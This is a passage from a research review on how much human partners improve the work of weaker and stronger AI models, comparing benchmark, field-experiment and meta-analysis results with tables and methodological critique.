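| DeepSeek-V3 | 73 | 55 | 38 | 90 | 4.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 69 | 19 | 119 | 12.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56 | 80 | 26 | 110 | 13.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.3 points |

On this count, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini gained almost the same amount, although GPT-4.1-mini had solved far fewer tasks alone. DeepSeek-V3 had solved more tasks alone than Claude Sonnet 4 but gained only a third as much, mainly because, with a partner, it failed more than half of the tasks it had solved alone. Only Llama-3.1-8B fits a simple link between baseline strength and gain. It had the most room to improve, but with a partner it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks it had failed alone.

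Each agent attempted each task only once per arrangement, so chance inflates the counts of both repaired and spoiled tasks. The net gains are more reliable. GPT-4.1's net gain of 51 tasks is too large to be luck, but DeepSeek-V3's gain of 17 could be. The study has no retry baseline, so it can't show how much an agent would have gained from simply working longer.

Some of the gain also came from the design of the tasks. In the retail, telecoms and airline tasks, the customer holds facts that the agent needs, so an agent working alone has to guess. Coding is a fairer test because the agent gets the specification at the start. Working with a partner on coding added 26.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 13.0 for GPT-4.1, 8.7 for DeepSeek-V3, 7.8 for GPT-4.1-mini and nothing for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4 started 13 points behind GPT-4.1, and both finished at 52.2%.

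### Two ways to gain nothing

Although the user took 41% of the steps in Llama-3.1-8B's coding tasks, the agent produced something that could count as an answer in only 36% of tasks, and its success rate stayed at 1.7%. The model couldn't do the work, even with a partner who answered questions and commented on drafts.

Claude Sonnet 4 failed differently in the research tasks. It delivered a proposal in 87% of them, but none passed, with or without a partner. The user took 11% of the steps, the smallest share in the study. Wu and colleagues conclude that the agent finished too early, without consulting its partner. When GPT-4.1 did the same tasks, the user took 20% of the steps, and the agent's success rate rose from 13% to 67%.

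This kind of failure could not occur in the grids of students and advisers, because the student automatically received a comment after every failed attempt. It might also be easier to fix than Llama's, perhaps with an instruction to check with the user before finishing.

But more consultation doesn't guarantee a larger gain. Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of the bargaining tasks, even though the user took 94% of the steps. The research results have another possible explanation. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gained there, and GPT-4.1 played both the user and the judge. If models from one family favor similar proposals, the user's advice may have raised those agents' scores by steering them toward proposals the judge favors.

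### When the user speaks first

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on coding and research in a version where the user gives relevant information at a fixed point instead of waiting for a question.

| | Alone | Equal partnership | User also volunteers information | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 115 tasks | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% | 19 | 6 |
| Research, 30 tasks | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 8 | 7 |

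The last two columns compare the more active user with equal partnership. With the more active user, 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership were solved, and 13 that had been solved failed. Among research tasks, 7 of the 20 solved under equal partnership failed with the more active user, which left a net gain of one task.

An AI judge reviewed the 13 broken tasks and attributed seven to information that came too early and six to information that was redundant or distracting. It found no case in which the user had misled the agent, so accurate help can still do harm, as with the hints for image questions. A person watching the work might do less harm than this user, who followed a fixed schedule even when the agent was doing well. Chance may also explain some of the changes, since each task again had a single run.

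### How closely a simulated partner resembles a person

Four people reviewed 79 of the HAS-Bench scenarios and judged 91% of them realistic and usable. Their review covered the tasks, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 behaves like a real customer or colleague.

Success rates depended heavily on which model simulated the user. On a sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 15.0% alone, 26.7% with a copy of itself as the user and 40.0% with DeepSeek-V3. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 8.3% alone, 11.7% with a copy of itself and 21.7% with GPT-4.1. Every combination of agent and simulated user did better than the agent alone, so the benefit of a partner doesn't depend on one particular simulator. The ranking of agents by gain is less certain, because with GPT-4.1 as the user, Claude Sonnet 4 gained slightly more than GPT-4.1 on this sample, while GPT-4.1 gained more on average over the six fields.

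The simulated user's personality also affected success. Wu and colleagues gave the user three personalities in each field while keeping the task and the user's private information the same. In bargaining, the user was a collaborator, a hard bargainer or a compromiser, and the gap between GPT-4.1's highest and lowest success rates was 63 percentage points. The gap was 33 points in research and 22 in coding, but less than 7 in each of the customer-service fields. In open-ended work, changing the partner can therefore affect success more than changing the model.

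Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated users resemble real ones on an index from 0 to 100. The index combines how users write, share information, ask questions and react to errors with how they rate the agent and how often the agent succeeds with them. Real people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and its writing style was especially unlike a person's (45, against 87 for real people). More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored between 47 and 67.

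*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar problem for coding and writing. Its 24 simulated users lacked some of real users' behavior patterns and showed some that real users don't have. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step towards covering the full range of users.

Testing with a clear, cooperative partner probably inflates the results of weak agents more than those of strong ones. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues replaced clear corrections with real complaints, the small model's normalised gain fell sharply, while the large model's barely changed. If the same holds for long tasks, real users would help weak agents even less than HAS-Bench suggests.

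### What people add to stronger agents

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied newer agents on the open-ended job of creating a benchmark for other AI agents. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, had to choose what to test, find sources, write ten tasks and write the code to grade them. It then revised the benchmark over ten rounds, using the scores of models that attempted it. Low scores can mean that a benchmark is hard, but they can also mean that it is impossible or faulty, so an AI reviewer checked each version for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness. The hardest version that passed became the final benchmark.

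In one run, the agent worked without human direction. In others, a person directed the work on two benchmarks, either by stating the aim in one sentence or by writing a detailed specification and choosing the source material. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can judge if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, and Graveyard Bench asks for research ideas that avoid known dead ends. The next table gives the scores of two models that did not help build the tests.

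| Human direction | Nemotron (30 billion weights) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, agent chooses the topic | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed | 52 | 84.4 |

Detailed direction produced the hardest test in both cases, but the comparison with no direction is weak because it relies on a single autonomous run in which the agent also picked a different topic. A fairer comparison is between one sentence of direction and detailed direction on the same topic. Claude Opus 5 scored lower on the tests built with detailed direction, by 17.2 points on Rebuttal Bench and 6.3 on Graveyard Bench. Each benchmark has only ten tasks, so one task can move the score by up to ten points, and the Graveyard Bench result could easily be noise.

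A third benchmark, about bugs that quietly make model training less effective, gives a cleaner comparison. After five rounds the agent had stalled, with Muse Spark 1.1 still scoring above 92 on its own test. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies. One continued alone, while the other received three instructions from a person: set a job that takes several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired program behaves.

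| Model taking the test | Agent continues alone | Agent continues with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron | 83.8 | 48.8 |

Both copies had the same history, topic and sources, and both could keep revising, so the unguided copy is a baseline for retrying without human instructions. The instructions seem to have helped a great deal, but the evidence comes from a single run that was split once.

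Only Muse Spark 1.1 built the tests (Claude Opus 5 just took them), so the study can't show whether a weaker builder would have gained more or a stronger one less. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with a narrower human contribution. Agents chose data for training small language models in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding. In the human-supervised version, the agent still found the data, but a person decided which entries to use. This resembles a direct edit. The next table shows the average score over the five subjects.

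| Small model | Before training | Best agent alone | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

Human supervision clearly helped only with Ministral-3-3B. The other differences are small, and the agents' scores in individual subjects typically varied by one to three points between repeated training runs. The averages also don't show declines in some subjects. For Ministral-3-3B, human supervision raised the mathematics score from 38.9 to 65.7 but lowered the science score from 27.7 to 19.7. Qwen3-4B's science score also fell below its starting level.

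The person may have helped partly by reading the training data, which the agents had neglected to do. In 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged, the agent selected its training data without opening a single full entry. One run with Claude Opus 5 initially favored short mathematics answers because more of them fit within the budget, and the trained model's mathematics score fell by 20 points. The agent corrected this in the next round. A person who reads the entries might catch such a problem sooner, but so might an agent told to read a sample.

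### Private information, authority and skill

A person can contribute private information about the goal, authority to decide, or skill at the task. The same message often combines these, but using a stronger model affects the value of each differently.

#### Private information

The airline customer's choice of cabin is private information, like the intent missing from Ye and Yin's written requirements.

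Suppose a customer is equally likely to want either of two cabins, and an agent that knows which one the customer wants will complete the booking with probability *s*. An agent that guesses succeeds with probability *s*/2, so asking adds *s*/2. Now suppose instead that the person helping has no private information but is good at the task, and can bring any agent with a lower success rate up to 70%.

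| Agent's success rate when it knows the goal | Gain from private information | Gain from the person's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 50 points |
| 60% | 30 points | 10 points |
| 95% | 47.5 points | 0 points |

A stronger agent gains less from the person's skill, as the hypothesis predicts, but more from the person's private information, because it is more likely to finish the job once it knows what the person wants.

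A stronger agent may also guess better, for example by noticing that the customer always flies economy. If it guesses correctly with probability *q*, asking adds *s*(1 − *q*). A stronger agent therefore gains less from asking only if its better guessing outweighs its better execution. Access to the customer's past bookings could raise *q* for a weak agent too, so the value of asking depends on the agent's information as well as its ability.

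HAS-Bench provides some evidence on when to ask for help. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one kind of help at a time and measured how many of its earlier failures it repaired. When the user had left requirements out of the original request, the model repaired 29% of failures with clarification and 17% with feedback, so asking before starting worked better than correcting a draft. For work that needed repeated checking, it repaired 31% with feedback and 14% with clarification. On most types of task, it did worse with all three kinds of help together than with the best single kind, although some groups were small.

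Private information can't explain all of these repairs. When the user held facts that the agent lacked, letting the user only approve or block actions repaired 33% of failures, compared with 48% for clarification. The user may have revealed some facts while responding to requests for approval, and some of the second attempts may have been luckier. The experiment also used only GPT-4.1, so it doesn't test whether private information becomes more valuable as agents improve.

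#### Authority

Permission differs from information because a model can't obtain it by correctly guessing what someone would allow. HAS-Bench has 35 tasks with sensitive actions, such as changing a customer's booking, and counts a run as safe only if the user approved every such action beforehand. GPT-4.1 was safe in all valid runs when it could ask for approval, compared with 51% when it could ask only for clarification and 54% with feedback alone.

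Equal partnership made all five models safer, by 26.9 points on average. Even Llama-3.1-8B became safer, although it didn't complete more tasks. These gains come partly from how safety is measured, since an agent working alone can't obtain approval and counts as safe only if it leaves the sensitive action undone.

As agents improve, people may find fewer proposals to reject, so their decisions may add less to the success rate. But a bank customer still has the right to decide where their money goes, even if the agent would choose the same payment. A study that measures only task success leaves out this part of the person's contribution.

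#### Skill

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much skilled help can improve a weaker model's performance. In its benchmark, Trainee-Bench, the agent is a new intern at a simulated company and has to find instructions in files or ask colleagues. On a set of hard tasks, human-written hints raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.24 to 0.83, where 1 means that it completed every required step. Repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 0.04.

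Two worked examples separate missing facts from missing skill. In the first, GPT-4o had to choose advertising channels within a budget.

| Hint for the advertising task | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Correct population data | 0.62 |
| A suitable method for choosing within a budget | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Each hint helped on its own, and the two together were enough. In the other task, planning a team event, hints giving the correct dates and data files raised the score from 0.17 to 0.72. More hints about which data to use, and then a complete strategy, did not raise it further, because GPT-4o still made mistakes in the calculations. Guidance likewise stopped helping Llama-3.1-8B in coding when the remaining problem was execution.

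Unlike the customer's private choice of cabin, the facts in these hints were available to GPT-4o, which could have worked out the population data from maps and found the event dates in a calendar. A better agent can find such facts itself. Without hints, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.56 on the benchmark's hard tasks, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4o. Fu and colleagues gave hints only to GPT-4o, but a model that already finds most of the clues would probably gain less from hints.

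Much of the help people gave in the benchmark-building study was also know-how. They used the one-sentence brief mostly to say what they wanted, and the detailed specifications and mid-run instructions to explain how to build a good test. A stronger agent may learn to build one without that help. Li and colleagues argue that people do not yet know how to delegate the choice of which problems are worth making difficult. To the extent that this choice depends on what the researchers care about, it is private information, and a more capable agent would still have to ask.

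## People working on the output of weak and strong models

Few researchers have paired real people with models of different strengths, which is necessary to find out how the value of a person's help changes as models get stronger.

The person's job also varies between these studies. People may write the final text, choose the final answer, comment on the model's attempts or take over the problem. The job affects which models can benefit, because a model that revises its own answer has to use the feedback, while a model that ignores every comment can still be useful if the person writes or chooses the final answer.

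### Professionals writing with one of 13 models

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific. Screening removed about 90% of applicants, and 79% of those who remained had at least three years' experience. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no AI.

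The tasks imitated office work and took 26 minutes on average. In one, participants wrote a memo of 250 to 300 words on an online grocer's test of four checkout pages, including a confidence interval for each page's conversion rate. In another, managers chose between three steel suppliers and justified the choice. People could chat with the model as they liked, but they submitted their own final text. They earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if it scored at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 7. Professionals with more than five years' experience in the same field graded the answers.

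Merali also collected 109 answers that 11 of the models wrote alone, and had them graded with the same rubric. This comparison covers only the written tasks because the models lacked the tools, such as spreadsheets, that the other tasks required.

| | Model alone | Person with model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | about 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 | +0.6 to +1.0 |
| Strongest models | about 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

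People without AI averaged 3.5 on these tasks. Working with a person thus seems to improve a weak model's result and worsen a strong one's, which fits the hypothesis that human feedback helps weaker models more.

The trends are more reliable than the individual scores. For every tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model, the grade of its unaided answers rose by 0.51 points (95% interval about 0.2 to 0.8), while the grade of people's work with the model changed by −0.03 points (about −0.33 to 0.27). If the two estimates are independent, the difference between the trends is unlikely to be due to chance. But the second interval includes an improvement about half as steep as the models' own, so the experiment doesn't rule out that people's work improved with stronger models.

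The scores near 6.0 are probably too high. Each model wrote only about ten answers, so its average has a standard error of roughly half a point, and the highest of 11 averages is likely to be inflated by chance. At 0.51 points per tenfold increase, a rise from 3.3 to 6.0 would take more than five such increases. Merali counts only about four between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of 2025.

In one regression in the paper, grades on written tasks rise by 0.032 points for each month later that a model was released, which appears to contradict the flat trend. But the regression includes people who worked without AI and treats them as if they had used a model from November 2022. The difference between having AI and not having it could produce that rise even if every model were equally helpful.

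### Did people make good drafts worse?

Merali concludes that people degraded the strongest models' output by pulling it towards their own level. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because the models' unaided answers were separate from the drafts that participants worked on. No draft was graded both before and after a person edited it.

People working with models that score 3.5 alone got final grades of about 4.3. If the final grade were an average of the person's 3.5 and the model's grade, it would have been 3.5, so a simple pull towards the person's level can't explain both ends of the table either. People must have added something at the weak end, perhaps by catching mistakes that the model made and they would not have made themselves.

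A simpler possibility is that people wrote most of the memo themselves and used the model for help that even the weakest one could give, such as an outline or better wording. That would raise scores from about 3.5 to about 4.3, whichever model people had. They would not have made an excellent draft from the model worse, because they would not have asked it for a draft. Participants rated how much they used the model at 3.6 out of 5, which is compatible with partial use.

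Low effort alone is a poor explanation. The easiest approach is to paste in the whole task and submit the reply, which should get the same grade as the model alone. If most participants had done this, their grades would have risen with the strength of the model. Some people probably did work very quickly. Average time was only about 6% lower with AI, but average base earnings per minute were 50% higher, which a minority of very fast submissions could explain. Low effort could still have mattered if people typed a short version of the task and got a worse answer than the full text would have produced.

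The pay scheme gave people no reason to aim above 5, since a 7 earned the same bonus. That could narrow the range of grades near the top, but the average of 4.3 was well below the bonus threshold. Participants who rewrote a draft worth 5 or 6 into a 4 lost $15, so they must have failed to recognize how good the draft was or had some other reason to change it.

One such reason may have been that participants feared looking as if they had used AI. Submissions graded 0 or 1 earned nothing, and Merali writes that such grades typically reflected ignored instructions or "evidence of bot usage". It is unclear whether the penalty for bot usage applied to participants who were allowed to use a model, or whether participants knew about it. If they knew, they had a reason to rewrite fluent AI text in their own words.

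The paper mentions no time limit, but participants were paid a fixed amount per task, which rewards speed. They may therefore have used a better model to finish sooner instead of writing a better memo. The evidence for this is weak, because among participants with AI, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 6% less time, an estimate compatible with no effect (p = 0.31). The better-known figure of 8% less time per year of model progress comes from a calculation that again includes participants without AI.

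Grader preference could also explain some of the gap. The paper doesn't report whether graders knew which answers came from a model alone. Even if they didn't know, professionals may reward polish and tidy structure, as the AI judges in earlier experiments did. A participant who rewrote a polished answer more plainly would then lose points without making it less correct. Grader preference can't explain the whole gap, because weak models also write fluently and got much lower grades.

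To separate these explanations, researchers could give people finished drafts of known quality and pay them for each point their edits add to the score. Graders who don't know where each draft came from would score it before and after editing. The tasks would also need to leave people something to contribute. In Merali's written tasks, the model could read all the relevant facts, so participants had none of the private information that made a human partner valuable in the airline example.

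### Choosing the final answer after a conversation

A person who chooses an answer can keep a good one without rewriting it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment of this kind from ChatBench, a 2025 dataset. It covers 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with a randomly assigned model, either Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-4o. They earned $0.10 for each correct answer.

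Comparing average scores could confuse a helpful model with able people or easy questions. To separate them, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. With σ as the S-shaped curve from the hint experiments, their model is

chance of a correct answer alone = σ(θ − β)

chance of a correct answer with AI = σ(κ + *m* − β − γ).

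Here θ is the person's ability when working alone, κ is their ability when working with AI, and β is the difficulty of the question. γ is how much easier or harder the question becomes when AI is available, and *m* is the contribution of the particular language model. Because people were randomly assigned to models, a difference in *m* reflects the models and not their users.

The paper reports what each model adds to the person. The question here is what the person adds to each model, so the last row of the next table compares the pair with the model alone. The ranges in that row are approximate because they combine the average human score with two of the paper's estimates of the model's benefit.

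| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 39% | 71% |
| Person alone | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Person with model | about 68% to 72% | about 76% to 80% |
| Points the model adds to the person | about 13 to 16 | about 20 to 24 |
| Points the person adds to the model | about 29 to 33 | about 5 to 9 |

Llama, the weaker model, gained far more than GPT-4o from having a person involved. Its normalised gain was also higher, at around 50% compared with 15% to 30% for GPT-4o, so having more room for improvement isn't the only reason. A more basic reason is that people working alone scored 16.5 points higher than Llama did.

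This helps explain why Llama-3.1-8B gained about 30 points on ChatBench but nothing in HAS-Bench, where it had to complete long tasks itself with a partner's help. Its low uptake of feedback mattered much less on ChatBench because the person chose the answer. The weakest models therefore fail to benefit from people only when they have to do the final work themselves.

Adding a person also narrowed the gap between the models from 32 points to about six. The gap narrowed with Merali's professionals too, but here the strong model, GPT-4o, still improved. One likely reason is that GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong, which left people more to correct. Checking a choice between a few options is also easier than judging a 300-word memo.

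People seem to have got less out of GPT-4o than they could have. If a person and a model made independent mistakes, and the pair was right whenever either would be right alone, the pair would score 73% with Llama and 87% with GPT-4o. The actual score was close to 73% with Llama but clearly below 87% with GPT-4o. Real mistakes overlap on hard questions, so 87% is probably out of reach, but the calculation suggests that people had more trouble combining their knowledge with GPT-4o's than with Llama's.

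The paper's estimates of how people's answers changed support the same conclusion. With Llama, 12.3% of answers were ones people would have got right alone but got wrong with AI, mostly on questions where Llama's advice was wrong. With GPT-4o, the share was 8.6%, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. These figures come from simulations with the fitted statistical model rather than from observed changes in people's answers, so chance may inflate them. If they are roughly right, making GPT-4o more accurate would remove less than half of the remaining harm.

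People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so the benefit didn't come only from adopting its answers. When both partners would probably have been wrong alone, the pair did 4.6 points better than they would have by always following the more accurate partner. Conversation seems important for this. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received AI advice with an explanation but couldn't reply. In that dataset, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

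Skill at the task was only part of what made someone a good partner. The correlation between people's ability when working alone and their ability with AI was 0.34. People whose messages took more account of what the AI knew or needed to know also did better with it, but not when working alone. An AI model scored the messages, and the study didn't vary this habit experimentally, so it may be a sign of some other skill. The difference between the two models' contributions was about the same for people of high and low ability. The study tested only two models, both from 2024, so it can't show at what level of model ability the benefit of a human partner would disappear.

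The benefit of human input may already have disappeared in some specialist fields. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to several leading models of 2025. The participants used the models as they wished and submitted their own answers to difficult biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models alone often outscored the people using them.

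Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people failing to get the best work from the models. Weak motivation may also have contributed, since most participants on the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers. But Merali found a similar loss among experienced professionals who could double their pay, so such losses can occur without inexperience or poor incentives. Judging how common they are requires pooled evidence on people working with AI.

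### Commenting without touching the answer

In the experiments above, the person controlled the final answer. *InterFeedback* (Zhao, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback in a stricter sense, where the person comments and the model has to correct its own answer. One trained user, who understood all the questions, helped four leading models of the time with 120 tasks. Eighty were visual logic puzzles, such as finding the next shape in a sequence, and the rest covered mathematics, coding and expert-level questions with images.

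The user commented only on wrong answers, so the feedback could not make a right answer wrong. The first comment was a simple description that pointed towards the answer. If the model failed again, the user gave a fuller explanation, and the third comment stated the answer. The next table includes only results from before the third comment, and its last two columns are calculated from the paper's results for each round.

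| Model | Right at first | Errors fixed in round one | Errors fixed by round two | Points gained by round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 37% | 57% | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 42% | 68% | 41.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 46.7% | 39% | 58% | 30.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.3% | 37% | 68% | 35.0 |

Over two rounds, every model fixed more than half of its errors. Zhao and colleagues stress that even the best models corrected fewer than half, but this is true only of each round separately. The two models that started ahead gained fewer points, while the share of errors fixed shows no clear trend with baseline strength. We would expect this pattern if stronger models gained less only because they had fewer errors to fix, but four models are too few to establish that.

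It is unclear how much the comments themselves helped, because most questions had four options and the study didn't measure how many errors the models would fix by retrying without comments. A model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would fix a third of its errors in the first round and another third in the second. The total, 67%, is about the same as the best two models achieved when a knowledgeable person explained the problem. The researchers saw signs of such guessing when o1, given the same comments in two separate runs, tried the options in different orders.

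The feedback may still have helped more than this comparison suggests, since models in *Feedback Friction* often returned to options already identified as wrong. But telling a model only that its answer is wrong can help a lot on questions of this kind. In a separate test with feedback from GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-7B fixed 72.2% of a set of mathematics errors when told only that they were wrong, and 66.8% when also given an explanation.

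Relying on one user kept the help consistent across the four models, but it also made the results depend on how well that person explains things. A different person might have changed both the gains and the ranking of the models.

### Handing the problem to an expert

A person can also solve the problem for the model. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built HILA, a system in which the model decides when to ask for a solution. Three copies of a small model work on a problem for three rounds. In each round, a copy can endorse another copy's solution, write a new one or defer to an expert, whose solution then replaces its own. The expert doesn't comment on or edit the model's attempt.

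In the main experiments, a language model acted as the expert. GPT-4o mini helped the Llama models, and the stronger GPT-4o helped the Qwen models, which were already better at the tasks. The next table gives the results on grade-school mathematics. It also includes the best score from several methods in which copies of the model work together without an expert, which is a fairer comparison than a single attempt.

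| Model | One attempt | Best team without expert | HILA | Points over best team | Share of the team's failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 45.3% | 76.3% | 83.9% | 7.5 | 32% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 72.8% | 84.9% | 89.9% | 5.0 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 83.3% | 87.9% | 91.2% | 3.3 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 90.7% | 92.8% | 94.7% | 1.9 | 26% |

Compared with one attempt, the weakest model gained 38.6 points and the strongest 4.0. Teamwork without any expert could produce most of the weakest model's gain. Measured against the best team, the gains still shrank as models improved, but the normalised gain stayed between 26% and 33%. This is close to a constant recovery rate, as one would expect when the model receives complete solutions.

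These scores also include the effect of training, because HILA teaches the model when to defer and then trains it on the expert's solutions, which changes its weights. Yang and colleagues tested the system with the larger Llama model before this training. It scored 88.2% on grade-school mathematics, so it already had most of its advantage over the best team. On a broad test of general knowledge, however, it scored 68.3%, slightly below the best team's 69.9%.

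The expert's quality mattered a great deal. The next table shows the same untrained system with three different experts, along with the best team without an expert.

| Expert | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (best team) | 84.9% | 20.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.3% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 36.7% |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the expert, the system did worse than the best team without an expert. The two systems differ in other ways, but one would expect a worse result when a model replaces its own solution with another that may be no better.

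## People with AI compared with AI alone: pooled studies and theory

In Merali's experiment, the strongest models scored higher alone than with people, while Riedl and Weidmann's participants improved on GPT-4o. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can show which outcome is more common. For their meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106, which provided 370 comparisons.

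The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and ratings of quality. To pool the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to an effect size called Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points.

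| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

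AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a benefit to people were more likely to be published, so that benefit may be overstated. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two alone.

The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to whether people help weaker AI more. Adding a person lowered the AI's performance by about half a standard deviation when the AI was better than the person. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person by nearly as much, so it must have outperformed the AI by even more.

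Chance errors in the measured scores probably exaggerate this contrast a little, as they can in comparisons of single agents and teams.

### Weaker than the person, or weaker than other models

In these results, "weaker" means weaker than the person, not weaker than other models. For example, in one experiment in the collection, people judged either whether hotel reviews were fake or which bird was in a photograph, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

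| | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Points the person adds to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 |

The AI alone performed equally well on the two tasks and had equal room to improve, but people improved its result on one and worsened it on the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That judgment matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

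Results also differed between decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference was statistically significant, but there were only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, and their average gain could be zero.

Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks may be easier to share, since the person can supply an idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, both partners made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this division helps (*g* = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87). The advantage for creation tasks may not last as models improve. In Merali's study, professionals wrote memos, which is a creation task, and the strongest models still did better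 without them.

### How far the pooled results apply to current models

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*) caution that most of the pooled experiments predate today's leading language models. The AI was often a simple classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category. A person can accept or reject a classifier's verdict but usually can't ask it to explain a step or reconsider. That may be why Riedl and Weidmann's participants, who could talk to GPT-4o, did better with it than it did alone, even though it was stronger than they were.

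The results also varied widely between experiments. In the comparison with the better partner, about 98% of the variation could not be explained by sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular person and model. The importance of relative strength is the finding most likely to carry over to current models, much more so than the sizes of the gains and losses.

A newer synthesis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, released in December 2025, reanalyzed the same 74 papers without adding new experiments. It found that most of the studies gave people few ways to learn how to work with the AI, such as being told afterwards whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence was tentative. The AI's explanations were associated with gains when people got the feedback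 and with losses when they didn't.

This suggests that some of the pooled loss comes from inexperience with the particular AI, and that the loss might shrink after people have worked with it for months. But the studies also differed in many other ways, so only an experiment that varies people's opportunity to learn could establish the cause.

### Two thresholds for a person who double-counts evidence

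*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a mathematical explanation for why a person might help a weak AI and hold back a strong one. In its model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from several pieces of evidence, some of them shared. The person then combines the two estimates as if they came from separate evidence, and so counts the shared pieces twice. For example, a doctor who has read a scan may take an AI's agreement as independent confirmation, even though the AI read the same scan.

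The model measures the amount of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Let *h* be the precision of the person's evidence, *a* that of the AI's, and *k* that of what both know before seeing any evidence. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The average squared errors are then

person alone: 1/(*k* + *h*)

AI alone: 1/(*k* + *a*)

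person with AI: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *k* + *h* + *a*.

The last term is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when the person and the AI share no evidence. The next table gives the errors when *k* and *h* are both 1 and the person has 67% of the AI's evidence. The final column shows the error if the same person weighed the two estimates correctly.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Person with AI, no double-counting |
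|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
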